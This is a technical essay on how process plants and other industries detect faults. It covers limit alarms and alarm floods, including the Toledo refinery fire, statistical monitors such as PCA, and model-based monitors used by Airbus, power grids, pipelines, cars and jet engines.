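In a working plant, unlike in a competition, operators have to respond to a monitor's alarms for years, and engineers have to keep the monitor accurate. Almost all process plants use limit alarms, but many alarm systems overload the operators. A few named sites have used multivariate statistics for years, though nobody seems to know how many plants use them.

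### How plants set and manage limit alarms

Two documents shape how process plants manage alarms: Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024), and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Safety Centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), draws on both and defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act.

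Engineers set the alarm limit between the normal range and the point at which automatic protection is triggered. In the simulated plant of *OperAItor*, a worsening fault may first raise an alarm, then trip an interlock and finally stop the plant. The limits must be far enough apart to give the operator time to respond.

A reading that hovers around its limit could set off the same alarm dozens of times. Engineers prevent this with a deadband. A high alarm with limit $L$ and deadband $h$ turns on when the reading reaches $L$ but turns off only when the reading drops below $L-h$. They can also add a delay, so the alarm sounds only if the reading stays past the limit for a set time. Operators can temporarily hide, or "shelve", an alarm they already know about.

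The cooling plant of a particle detector at Fermilab uses all three features. According to *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025), critical alarms there notify staff at any hour, while other alarms do so only during business hours.

ISA-18.2 also describes more elaborate methods, such as switching off most of a unit's alarms while the unit is shut down. These methods require someone who knows the plant to write rules for each piece of equipment.

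Limit alarms therefore need upkeep too. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that any alarm system gets worse without upkeep, and that at existing plants the reason for an alarm is often unclear. The remedy is rationalisation, in which a team reviews each alarm, decides whether the plant needs it and gives it a priority. This takes a lot of work, so under the guidance, plants with acceptable alarm figures can deal only with "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most often.

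### Measured alarm rates

EEMUA recommends an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady operation, or fewer than 144 a day, and no more than 10 in the first ten minutes after a major upset. It calls 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes hard to cope with, and expects operators to stop using the alarm system if there are more than 100.

The limit of 10 has some experimental support. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, cite a study that used video recordings of operators in simulator training to estimate that they needed about 49 seconds for each alarm. If operators should be busy at most 80% of the time, they need about a minute per alarm, or ten minutes for ten alarms.

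Reising and Montgomery, who worked for Honeywell and ChevronTexaco, collected alarm records from 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America, in the early 2000s. About a third of the consoles met the target alarm rate for steady operation. The participating companies admitted that their better consoles were over-represented, so typical rates were probably higher. However, the averages include upsets, which makes them look worse against a target meant only for steady operation.

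The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives much higher figures from Matrikon, a vendor of industrial software:

| | Average alarms per ten minutes | Peak alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA guideline | 1 | 10 |
| Oil and gas (Matrikon) | 6 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals (Matrikon) | 9 | 180 |
| Power (Matrikon) | 8 | 350 |
| 37 consoles, early 2000s | 2.3 | Over 100 at 24 consoles |

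Matrikon's figures are rough. Its daily total of 2,000 alarms for the power industry would be 14 every ten minutes rather than 8. But in both sources, peaks are a bigger problem than averages. Only two of the 37 consoles never had more than 20 alarms in ten minutes, and those two may not have had a major upset while the companies were collecting data.

At these rates, operators can handle few additional alarms from another monitor. The 216 false alarms a day calculated earlier for 1,500 residuals would exceed EEMUA's daily allowance for one operator. A new monitor would have to replace existing alarms, raise very few of its own or send its results to someone other than the operator.

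### The fire at the Toledo refinery

On 20 September 2022, a cloud of naphtha vapour caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and killed two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) shows that one console averaged between 4.9 and 8.1 alarms an hour from January to March that year, close to EEMUA's guideline of six. In the 12 hours before the fire, the same console received 3,712 alarms, about one every 12 seconds.

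The trouble began with an upset in another unit that morning. In the early evening a drum of naphtha began to overfill, and at 5:41 an operator opened a valve to send the liquid to a gas-processing unit. A tower there filled up and overflowed into the fuel gas mix drum, which supplied gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers. The mix drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10, but no one in the control room radioed the outside operators until 6:17. The console received 55 alarms in those seven minutes. Workers released naphtha from the mix drum onto the ground, and the vapour ignited at 6:46.

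The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the gas-processing unit to the drum, which pointed to the source of the liquid. At one stage an alarm went off 22 times in a minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on the high-flow alarm, and the valve stayed open until after the fire.

The CSB concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. Six alarms accounted for 47% of the 765 that sounded in those 75 minutes, but without those six the operators would still have faced about 54 alarms every ten minutes, more than five times the level that counts as a flood. Removing repeats would have helped, but probably not enough. Besides the alarm flood, the investigators blamed inadequate protection against overflow and the refinery's failure to learn from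 a similar incident in 2019.

The plant had alarms on both the drum's level and the flow into it, so detection did not fail. A model-based monitor that only added another alarm would have made little difference. A monitor might have helped if it had shown the operators where the naphtha was going and let them ignore most of the other alarms.

The accident also exposed a gap in ISA-18.2, which recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. That is about 7.2 hours in 30 days, so a plant could have a seven-hour flood every month and still meet the target. On the day of the fire, the console was in flood for 16.5 hours, or 2.3% of a 30-day month. The IChemE Safety Centre would rate a month with that figure "sub-optimal" rather than "poor".

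The CSB asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for individual alarm floods. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* reports that the refinery now analyses alarm floods daily and has reviewed its alarms, and that the board closed its recommendation to the refinery in December 2024.

Alarm floods had contributed to accidents long before Toledo. Two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Before the 1998 explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, operators routinely ignored alarms, and the Energy Institute puts the total for one incident there at 8,500. Plants evidently kept using limit alarms for reasons other than their performance during upsets.

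### Multivariate statistics in service

Kourti, Lee and MacGregor (1996) give the most optimistic early account of multivariate statistics, in *Experiences with Industrial Applications of Projection Methods for Multivariate Statistical Process Control*. They had applied PCA and related methods to more than 30 processes in industries including steel, polymers, petroleum, pharmaceuticals and semiconductors, and they wrote that industry had accepted the methods rapidly.

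Much of this work was not monitoring, however. They list six published applications to continuous processes but describe only two as monitoring, those on a ceramic melter and a polymerisation process. In the other four, engineers analysed past behaviour or looked for the cause of a problem in a refinery's catalytic cracker, a pulp digester, a mineral-processing plant and a photographic paper process.

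Kourti and colleagues' two examples also use past data. In the first, a company supplied 498 days of data on 447 variables from a separation process. The main product had been too impure on seven of those days. Kourti and colleagues used partial least squares (PLS), a relative of PCA that finds the combinations of process variables most closely related to product quality. PLS identified the same variables as the company's engineers had, in a very small fraction of the time.

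The second example covers 44 batches of a polymer. The squared prediction error (SPE) for batch 28 exceeded its limit about three-quarters of the way through. The flow of one ingredient had jumped because an operator had entered the wrong setpoint and not noticed for some time. A monitor running during the batch would have caught the mistake immediately, but the researchers found it afterwards, so this example, like the first, is a trial. They add that several companies, which they don't name, had started using the methods in production.

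Two other systems have been in service longer. MacGregor and Cinar describe one of them in *Monitoring, Fault Diagnosis, Fault-Tolerant Control and Optimization*. It monitors an injection-moulding process where changes in raw material, temperature and humidity kept affecting product quality. Whenever $T^2$ exceeds its limit, an optimiser uses a PLS model to calculate new machine settings, which bring the process back to normal within one injection period. They report that the system had run for "many years" and greatly reduced scrap, but they do not say by how much, and MacGregor helped to develop it.

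The other is at the Hitura nickel mine in Finland, where the type of ore changes and each type needs different treatment. *Fault diagnosis methods and their applications in the process industry* describes a neural network that estimates the ore type from five quantities, such as the energy needed for grinding. The network is a self-organising map, which groups similar samples. The mine began using it in 1996, and its own staff maintained it. Users said it could identify the ore type approximately.

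A new lot of raw material or a new type of ore isn't strictly a fault, so these systems are only loosely examples of fault detection. But both connect the statistical result to something the staff can do, which is to change the machine settings in one case and the ore treatment in the other. Two cases are too few to prove that this is why the systems lasted, but operators have more reason to keep a monitor if they know how to respond to its output.

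The spread of the methods is harder to measure, and none of the three papers cited here gives the number of plants using them. In 1996, Kourti and colleagues wrote of rapid acceptance, yet MacGregor and Cinar, who cite work from as late as 2011, still describe the methods as "gaining acceptance". Reis and Gins (2017), in *Industrial Process Monitoring in the Big Data/Industry 4.0 Era*, say PCA and PLS have achieved high levels of success and acceptance in industry.

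### Control-loop monitoring at BASF

There are much better figures for the use of control-loop monitoring. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Controller Performance Monitoring*, by 2014 the chemical company BASF had applied it to more than 30,000 loops at its Ludwigshafen site in Germany and more than 10,000 in Antwerp, and the oil company Saudi Aramco had applied it to about 15,000. The article is not a neutral account, because it belongs to a series of success stories and its contributors include an employee of each company. But it gives specific figures for named companies, while the 2016 survey of loop-monitoring users could not provide such figures for industry as a whole.

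Every feedback loop has a setpoint, a measurement and a controller output, so the same calculations work on a level loop and a temperature loop, and engineers do not have to describe the equipment around the loop. Most vendors of control systems sell software that runs these calculations. Many loops have problems for it to detect, since the IEEE Control Systems Society reports that only about 40% of industrial loops perform satisfactorily on average.

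Loop-monitoring results also go to engineers rather than operators. BASF's software shows the state of each unit on a colour-coded map, and engineers open detailed reports on the loops that need attention. After one diagnosis, they changed the control structure of a feed evaporator, and its operation became steadier. False alarms do less harm in loop monitoring because an engineer can spend an afternoon checking a warning about a badly tuned loop, while an operator in an alarm flood has a few seconds.

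But loop monitoring is useful for a narrower range of problems than model-based detection. It could easily miss the leak in the tank, because the level controller works well throughout.

### Why statistical monitors were cheaper to start

Plants already had years of measurements recorded by their computers. MacGregor and Cinar accept that model-based residuals work for electromechanical equipment that equations describe accurately. But they argue that complexity and changes over time make physical models of many other processes too expensive to develop and maintain.

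Statistical models can also use measurements that a physical modeller would leave out, such as the torque on a stirrer or the vibration of a machine, and they can work with missing readings. A process may have hundreds or thousands of measured variables, but these usually move in only about two to ten independent ways, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers article *Big Data* (2016). Engineers can therefore summarise the state of a large unit in a few charts, and use the same software on a digester and a polymer reactor.

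The preparation still takes skill. For the polymer batches, Kourti and colleagues discussed the 35 recorded variables with the plant's engineers and kept 11. The batches varied in length, so the researchers measured progress by how much of one ingredient had gone into the reactor. They also had to remove the abnormal batch before fitting the model. They do not say how many hours this took, so the saving over a physical model is plausible but unmeasured.

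Kourti and colleagues also note that engineers often add quantities calculated from mass and energy balances to the data. A monitor that uses these quantities is partly a physical model, as in the tank example, so some of the adoption credited to statistics may be adoption of model-based detection.

### Where statistical monitors fail

The main weakness of multivariate statistics is diagnosis. When a statistic exceeds its limit, engineers look at a contribution plot, which shows how much each variable added to it. For the leaking tank, SPE was 0.22, and the two flow meters contributed 0.11 each. The plot shows that the flows disagree, but not whether the tank is leaking or which meter might be wrong. A single mass-balance residual has the same limitation. In a larger plant, a fault's effects spread to other variables, so many of them show large contributions. Reis and Gins explain that data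 from normal operation do not show which variables affect which others, so the plot cannot separate the origin of a fault from its consequences.

MacGregor and Cinar acknowledge that interpreting the plot takes staff who know the plant well. If those people leave, the monitor still raises alarms, but nobody may be able to explain them.

According to Reis and Gins, the best detection method typically finds a fault seconds or at most minutes sooner than a good one, whereas finding the cause can take hours or days. If that is right, a more sensitive monitor does little to shorten most stoppages, which weakens the economic case for observers too. The argument does not apply to emergencies, though. At Toledo, the fire started only 36 minutes after the drum's first high-level alarm.

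PCA may also be less sensitive than its formulas suggest. Reis and Gins report that SPE can be quite insensitive to changes in the correlations between variables, and that PCA is mainly good at detecting shifts in average values. Controllers hold many averages constant, so the faults that feedback hides from limit alarms can also be hard to detect with PCA.

Retraining is the main maintenance task. The polymer monitor learned normal behaviour from 43 good batches. If the plant changed the recipe and made one batch a day, collecting another 43 would take about six weeks. Until the monitor is retrained, a change of operating point causes false alarms, as happened with the winning autoencoder in the 2025 engine competition. Reis and Gins say that traditional monitoring methods are no longer adequate for most current applications, partly because many processes never settle into a steady state.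 They may be overstating the problem, since they want to promote newer methods, but batch plants clearly do not fit the assumption of steady operation.

Recent tests suggest that simulator results are a poor guide to performance in real plants. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility, using disturbances that an attacker might cause. He allowed false alarms on 0.1% of healthy samples, or about 1.4 a day at one sample a minute. On the simulator, the classical detectors caught every case of six of the seven disturbances at the second of four severity levels. Detection rates fell by different amounts across methods on the plant data, where neural networks had the lowest rates. The two processes shared no equipment, so some of the drop may come from the change of process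 rather than the use of real data.

None of these accounts describes a statistical monitor that a plant switched off, but researchers seldom publish such failures, so we can infer almost nothing about how often plants abandoned them.

### What "favoured" means in 2026

Limit alarms are the standard method across the process industries. Some plants add multivariate statistics, and a few large companies use control-loop monitoring widely. Modern control systems make limit alarms easy to create, as the CSB points out, whereas someone has to make a case for a PCA monitor or an observer and then maintain it. Calling limit alarms "favoured" is therefore a little misleading, because it suggests that plants compared them with the alternatives and preferred them.

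Research on AI operators still relies on limit alarms. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), a language model responds to faults in a simulated plant. It acts when a new limit alarm goes off, and it also checks the plant every two hours. *OperAItor*, also tested in simulation, combines 22 limit alarms with PCA.

The first of these systems also has a dynamic model of the plant. Before each setpoint change, a simulator projects the plant's behavior six hours ahead and blocks the change if it would trip the plant or bring it too close to its limits. The designers use the model to check the response to a fault, but rely on fixed limits to raise the alarm.

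## Where model-based detection entered service

Several industries use model-based fault detection despite the cost of models, the false alarms and the work of certification. Airbus uses it on control surfaces, grid operators use it to find bad meter readings, and pipeline companies use it to look for leaks. Makers of cars and jet engines combine it with simpler checks. These cases show which obstacles companies can overcome and what made the effort worthwhile.

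### Oscillating control surfaces on the A380 and A350

An oscillatory failure makes a control surface, such as an elevator or rudder, swing back and forth without a command. The usual cause is a faulty electronic component or a mechanical breakage. According to *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* (Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2023), these failures are rare but put large loads on the structure. Designers have to strengthen the airframe against any oscillation that the flight control system might not stop in time, so detecting smaller oscillations could save weight.

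Airbus already had a model-based monitor for this fault on the A380. Goupil, Dayre and Brot, who all worked on flight control at Airbus, describe it in *From theory to flight tests* as a simple method that is certified and in service. The monitor uses the command and a model of the hydraulic actuator to calculate where the surface should be, then compares the result with the measured position. It counts how often the difference, or residual, swings past a threshold in alternate directions, and raises an alarm after enough swings.

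The benchmark that Keijzer and colleagues used has an actuator model of this kind. Apart from a small term for unmodelled behaviour, the speed of the actuator rod is

$$\dot p = V_c\,\sqrt{\frac{\Delta P + k_a\,\delta\,\mathrm{sgn}(V_c)/S}{\Delta P_{ref} + k_d V_c^2/S}}.$$

Here $V_c$ is the commanded speed, $\Delta P$ the hydraulic pressure, $\Delta P_{ref}$ a reference pressure, $\delta$ the surface's deflection and $S$ the piston's area. The coefficients $k_a$ and $k_d$ describe air loads and damping. The reference pressure is 21 newtons per square millimetre, but the actual pressure can range from 15 to 29. At low speed and without air loads, a healthy rod could therefore move up to 15% slower or 18% faster than commanded.

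The A380 monitor uses fixed typical values for pressure and damping and ignores air loads. This creates a multiplicative modelling error, which makes residuals grow with the plant's signals, so the monitor's residual grows when the pilot moves the controls sharply. The error was acceptable because the monitor could still detect every oscillation that mattered for the A380's structure.

For the A350, Airbus and the University of Bordeaux kept the alarm logic and improved the model. An extended Kalman filter estimates the actuator's changing parameters together with its position. Goupil and colleagues report that this shrank the fault-free residual enough to halve the smallest detectable oscillation, with false alarms still within operational requirements. The filter could in principle have adjusted its parameter estimates to fit the fault, hiding it. That risk is smaller than for a slow leak,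 because the oscillations are fast (1 to 10 a second in the benchmark), while fluid temperature and similar conditions change slowly.

Goupil and colleagues also give the requirements for such a monitor. False alarms must be rarer than failures of the flight control computer itself. The probability that a fault occurs and the monitor misses it must be below one in a billion per flight hour. If the fault occurs once in 10 million flight hours, the monitor may miss up to 1% of cases. The fault's rarity doesn't relax the false-alarm requirement, because a false alarm can occur in any hour of healthy flight.

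The certified A350 monitor is almost certainly the one for oscillatory failures, though it is easily confused with others from the same collaboration. Zolghadri writes that one of his monitors has flown on the A350 since January 2015 but does not name it. *Signal and model-based fault detection for aircraft systems* dates the first commercial flight to 15 January. Keijzer and colleagues, one of whom works at Airbus, identify the certified method as nonlinear filtering for oscillatory failures, which matches the Kalman filter that Goupil and colleagues describe.

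A monitor for jammed surfaces had reached flight tests. It adds a small Kalman filter to the existing check and halves the threshold. Airbus ran it for 70 hours over 15 A380 flights to test its robustness. Even with no false alarms, 70 hours can only show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about one per 23 hours, so Airbus also needed recorded flights and simulations. For safety reasons, its engineers do not inject faults during real flights.

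### The monitor for runaway surfaces

Zolghadri's worked example is a different monitor, which detects runaway, where a control surface moves without a command. It is meant to raise the alarm sooner than the existing check on the servo-valve current. According to the magazine Airways, hydraulic fluid on electronic cards can cause uncommanded movement of A350 elevators and rudders, and the US regulator has ordered a software update for the whole fleet.

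The new monitor uses a model with only two parameters:

$$\hat y(k) = a\,y(k-1) + b\,u(k-d),$$

where $y$ is the position of the surface, $u$ the command and $d$ a fixed delay. If a healthy surface covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the commanded position at each step, then $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$. The monitor keeps re-estimating both from recent data. During a runaway the surface ignores the command, so the command no longer helps to predict its position and the estimate of $b$ falls towards zero.

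The monitor compares its current estimate of $b$, with a margin of uncertainty, to a value and margin from healthy recordings, and raises an alarm when the two ranges stop overlapping. Zolghadri took an initial range for the threshold from a chi-squared table, then refined it by adding simulated runaways to real flight data. In steady cruise the command and position may hardly change, so the data contain little information about $b$. The monitor can then stop updating until the surface moves again.

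This design avoids several of the usual objections to models. The parameters come from data, and an engineer can fit the same equation to another surface or aircraft without deriving its physics. The monitor took 4.5 times as much processor time as the existing check, but this was only about 0.1% of the flight control computer's total.

The new monitor raised no false alarms on recorded A350 and A380 flights and detected every simulated runaway within the time allowed. Airbus then ran it in a flight control computer connected to a real actuator, and it again raised no false alarms. The tests covered four kinds of fault at two speeds, on the ground and in simulated cruise. The monitor was faster than the existing check in 11 of these 16 combinations, equally fast in four and slower in one.

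The slower case was a fast runaway on the ground, after a fault replaced the current to the servo valve with a false one. For the same fault in simulated cruise, the new monitor was no faster than the old check. These results somewhat weaken the case for the monitor, because fast runaways are the ones that put extra loads on the structure. Zolghadri places the monitor at technology readiness level 5 and proposes it as a supplement to existing practice, so its good test results do not mean it was adopted.

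### What happened to the ADDSAFE designs

ADDSAFE, a European project on Airbus flight controls that ran from 2009 to 2012, tested a wider range of methods. Its *Final Report Summary*, published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, stresses that existing monitors on all civil airliners already detected the faults the project studied. The project aimed to detect smaller faults sooner and so save weight and fuel.

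The faults included jammed, disconnected, oscillating and runaway surfaces, and errors in the sensors for flight parameters such as angle of attack. The teams tried Kalman filters, unknown-input observers, parity relations and several newer methods. CORDIS counts 14 designs, whereas Marcos, Peñín and Caramagno, in *Model-Based FDIR*, count 13. Most did well in simulation, but their computing needs varied greatly:

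| Share of processor capacity | Designs | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–2% | 5 | Excellent |
| 3–7% | 5 | Acceptable |
| 14–22% | 3 | Unrealistic |

The number of parameters to tune ranged from six to more than 40, counting each matrix element separately. Coding was also difficult, because flight software allowed only a limited set of operations and rounding could make filters above second order unstable.

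Airbus took five designs to its own test benches. One, from Deimos Space, used sensors across the whole aircraft to detect faults in the aileron actuators. Its designers chose the filter by H-infinity optimisation, which limits the worst-case effect of disturbances and modelling errors.

The designs had passed thousands of simulations but lacked robustness in the first bench tests. Earlier in the project, the teams had found unexpected differences between the simulator they designed with and the models Airbus used for validation. They corrected the problems over several test campaigns, and by the end the designs worked on real flight control computers. Fragility was therefore a real obstacle, but engineers could reduce it if someone funded repeated tests.

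According to CORDIS, the final ADDSAFE designs reached technology readiness level 5 or 6, short of flight testing. A follow-on project, RECONFIGURE, began in 2013 and studied fault detection together with controllers that adapt after a fault. The oscillation monitor in airline service on the A350 came from the separate collaboration with Bordeaux, not from ADDSAFE.

Airbus bore most of the modelling cost. It already had detailed aircraft models for other purposes and lent versions of them to the project. European funds paid for part of the research. A small process company would have neither such models nor a test bench for finding errors in them.

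### Limits of the Airbus success

None of these sources gives the weight that the monitors saved. Keijzer and colleagues think designers will remove structural reinforcement only when they have guarantees about which oscillations a monitor can detect, and regard such guarantees as an open challenge. This seems to conflict with the claim that better detection has already made aircraft lighter. The monitors may have allowed some weight savings, with larger ones still to come.

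A monitor can also be accurate but inadequate if its requirement is wrong. EASA (2022) required new flight control and avionics software on one A350-1000 model after a certification follow-up found errors in the calculated loads for oscillatory failures of the rudder. The FAA warned that such oscillations could lead to unacceptably high loads on the fuselage. Engineers use these load calculations to decide how small an oscillation the monitor must detect.

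Other methods can detect the same fault. Xue and Yao (2019), in *Oscillatory Failure Detection for Flight Control System Using Voting and Comparing Monitors*, relied on redundant signals and argued that model-based methods cannot cover all sources of oscillation. Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret (2016), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System*, tested an alternative that learns from data. Airbus appears to choose a method for each fault and has not committed to models in general.

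Most monitoring on airliners still uses the older methods. Goupil, Boada-Bauxell and colleagues write in *AIRBUS efforts towards advanced real-time Fault Diagnosis and Fault Tolerant Control* that manufacturers worldwide rely on hardware redundancy. EASA describes certified monitoring as mainly consistency tests, cross-checks, built-in tests and inspection.

### Bad readings in power grids

Electricity grids have used model-based detection for longer and on a larger scale. A control centre receives thousands of readings of voltage and power flow, some of them wrong. In 1970, Fred Schweppe and colleagues at MIT proposed state estimation, in which a computer finds the grid state that best fits all the readings. Large control centres now run it routinely.

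In linear form the model is $z = Hx + e$, where $z$ contains the readings, $x$ the voltages and phase angles at the grid's junctions, and $e$ the measurement errors. The matrix $H$ follows from the electrical properties of the lines and from which switches are closed. The computer chooses $\hat x$ to minimise

$$J = \sum_i \frac{(z_i - H_i\hat x)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $H_i$ is the $i$th row of $H$ and $\sigma_i$ is the expected error of meter $i$. If $J$ exceeds a chi-squared threshold, at least one reading is probably bad. The usual next step is to divide each residual by its own standard deviation, discard the reading with the largest result if it exceeds about 3, and solve again.

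Suppose one line brings 100 megawatts into a junction and two others carry away 60 and 40. Each meter has a standard error of 2 megawatts, and the meter on the 40-megawatt line wrongly reads 52. Measured outflow then exceeds inflow by 12 megawatts. The standard error of this imbalance is $2\sqrt{3}$, or about 3.5, so the imbalance is about 3.5 standard errors and the test detects the fault. But the scaled residual is the same for all three meters, so the test cannot identify the bad one. A second meter at the far end of the 40-megawatt line would make that possible.

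Utilities already needed the grid model to plan new lines and calculate power flows, and operators needed the estimated state to judge whether the grid could survive losing a line, so fault detection was a by-product. A bad reading is also easy to correct, because the computer can discard it and calculate the value from the other readings.

A state estimator's model still needs upkeep. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force found that the state estimator at the Midwest's regional grid coordinator had not worked properly for most of that afternoon. The model showed a line in use that was out of service, so the calculated flows did not match the readings. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on, and a second line with the wrong status then caused another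 mismatch. The estimator's failure was one of several causes of the blackout, and it left the coordinator without warnings it needed.

The test cannot detect some errors. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker who knows $H$ can add $Hc$ to the readings, for any vector $c$. This moves the estimate from $\hat x$ to $\hat x + c$ and leaves the residual unchanged. Ordinary meter faults are unlikely to match such a pattern, so this is a much greater problem for security than for maintenance.

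### Leaks in pipelines

A pipeline leak is the tank example on a larger scale. The monitor compares the flow in with the flow out and corrects for changes in the amount of liquid inside the pipe:

$$r = q_{in} - q_{out} - \frac{dV}{dt}.$$

Here $V$ is the volume of stored liquid at standard conditions. It depends on pressure and temperature along the whole line, which the operator measures at only a few points. Simple systems use the two flows alone, while more elaborate ones estimate $V$ with a hydraulic model of the pipeline.

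A pipeline 100 kilometres long and 60 centimetres in diameter holds about 28,000 cubic metres of crude oil. If it carries 1,000 cubic metres an hour and the average pressure falls by 5 bar in an hour, the oil expands enough to push out about 10 extra cubic metres, or 1% of the throughput. A monitor that did not correct for this would measure more oil leaving than entering, and a leak of the same size could go unnoticed. With a threshold of 1%, a leak just below it could release nearly 240 cubic metres a day.

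Operators usually compare the flows over several time windows. A short window detects a rupture within minutes, while a window of many hours averages out noise and detects smaller leaks. Averaging does not remove constant meter errors, which still hide the smallest leaks.

The *Leak Detection Study*, published in December 2012, examined how operators first learned of releases from hazardous liquid pipelines between January 2010 and July 2012. The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration commissioned it from the consultants Kiefner and Associates. The control room was the first to identify only about 17% of the releases. Employees, contractors and members of the public noticed most of the rest.

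The 17% is not the detection rate of model-based monitors, because some of the lines had no such monitor and many releases were too small for any flow balance to detect. But the control room's share also includes leaks that staff recognised from ordinary pressure or flow readings, so the monitors account for only part of it. The figure does show that software in the control room did not replace people on the ground.

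The rupture of an Enbridge oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010 is worse evidence for the technology, because the monitor did raise alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that control room staff attributed them to column separation, a gap in the liquid that forms when pressure falls and that makes the flow balance unreliable. They restarted the line twice, and most of the oil escaped during those restarts. Staff did not recognise the rupture for about 17 hours, until a gas company employee reported oil on the ground.

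The staff had a plausible explanation other than a leak because the model was known to fail under those conditions. The expense of shutting down a major pipeline also gives operators a reason to look for such explanations. A more accurate model would have helped, and so would a rule that the line must stay shut until someone has ruled out a leak.

Operators pay for a separate model of each pipeline, and few of the parameters can be reused on another line. They install model-based systems anyway because a large spill is very costly and US law requires leak detection. A 2019 rule extended that requirement to lines outside populated and environmentally sensitive areas, with an October 2024 deadline for existing lines. The rule requires an effective system but does not require a hydraulic model.

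### Diagnosis in cars and jet engines

Car makers adopted on-board diagnosis because the law required it. California's second set of requirements, OBD II, applied to new cars generally from the 1996 model year, and federal rules followed the same timetable. The car must monitor the parts that affect emissions and turn on a dashboard light when they deteriorate too far, which for many faults means far enough to raise emissions above 1.5 times the standard.

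Some of these checks use a model that the engine needs anyway. To inject the right amount of fuel, the engine computer can estimate the air flow as

$$\dot m = \eta\,\frac{V_d N}{2}\,\frac{p}{R\,T},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of the cylinders, $N$ the engine speed, $p$ and $T$ the pressure and temperature in the intake manifold, $R$ the gas constant of air and $\eta$ a filling efficiency measured on a test bench. The difference between this estimate and the air flow meter is a residual. A large difference could mean a faulty meter or a leak in the intake.

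Other checks involve little or no prediction. A misfire monitor checks for irregular crankshaft speed, and a catalyst monitor compares readings from oxygen sensors before and after the catalyst. All new American cars have on-board diagnosis, but it is unclear how much of it is model-based. The law specifies what the monitor must detect and leaves the method to the manufacturer.

Under the rules, the light usually comes on only if the fault appears on two separate trips, which reduces false alarms. Monitors may wait for driving conditions that give informative data, but California requires them to run often enough in ordinary use. For many faults, that means at least about a third of qualifying trips. Without that requirement, a manufacturer could avoid false alarms by designing a monitor that almost never ran.

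The manufacturer pays for the modelling and spreads the cost over a production run. A monitor that costs 5 million dollars to develop and calibrate would add 10 dollars to the cost of each car in a run of 500,000. A refinery would have to recover the same 5 million dollars from a single installation.

Requiring a monitor by law does not ensure that it serves its purpose. From model year 2009 on, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not in normal driving. Outside researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen, which wanted to hide the emissions, had also designed the cars' on-board diagnosis.

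Jet engine makers have a stronger commercial reason to look for faults. They build a detailed thermodynamic model to design each engine type, and can use it to calculate how wear in a compressor or turbine changes temperatures, pressures, shaft speeds and fuel flow. Near one operating point, the model reduces to $\Delta z = H\,\Delta h$, where $\Delta z$ is the difference between the measurements and the model's predictions, and $\Delta h$ is each component's loss of performance. This method, gas path analysis, dates from around 1970.

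If five engine components each have two health parameters, there are ten unknowns, too many to determine from seven suitable sensors. Engineers therefore add assumptions about which kinds of wear are likely and follow the trend over many flights. They can do this on the ground, and a doubtful result may lead only to an inspection. A manufacturer that charges the airline by the flying hour and pays for repairs itself keeps the savings from finding wear early.

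### Which conditions recur

The table compares the cases on five conditions that might explain adoption.

| Condition | Airbus oscillation monitor | Power grid | Pipelines | Cars | Jet engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model already built for another purpose | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Yes |
| Many identical copies | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each monitor | No |
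| Legal duty to detect the fault | Yes | Not when the method spread | Yes | Yes | Not specifically for wear |
| Duplicate hardware expensive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

An existing model helps in most of the cases, which supports the view that modelling cost is a real obstacle. But having a model is not sufficient, since process engineers also had models in their state estimators and rarely used them to diagnose faults. An existing model isn't strictly necessary either, because companies will pay for a new one when the loss they want to avoid is large enough, as they did for pipelines.

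Model-based detection is cheaper when a system has many identical copies, but every power grid and pipeline is different. Tuning and testing are much easier when the monitor looks for a narrow fault, as it does in every case except jet engines. Refineries differ most clearly on this point, because a monitor for a whole process unit has to deal with dozens of faults and many healthy changes that resemble them.

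A legal duty can get a monitor installed, but it cannot make people act on the alarm, as Marshall shows, or make the manufacturer honest, as Volkswagen shows. The cost of duplicate hardware does little to explain where model-based detection entered service, because so many industries bear that cost. Refineries would also save money if they needed fewer sensors, and Airbus kept its duplicate sensors and actuators even with model-based detection.

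ADDSAFE is the best test of whether these conditions are enough. All its designs had a good aircraft model, a narrowly defined fault, a large potential fleet and an interested manufacturer. Three still needed too much computing, others had too many parameters, and even the best five had not reached flight tests when the project ended. One reason may be that the existing monitors already met the safety requirements, so the only reason to adopt a new design was to save more weight.

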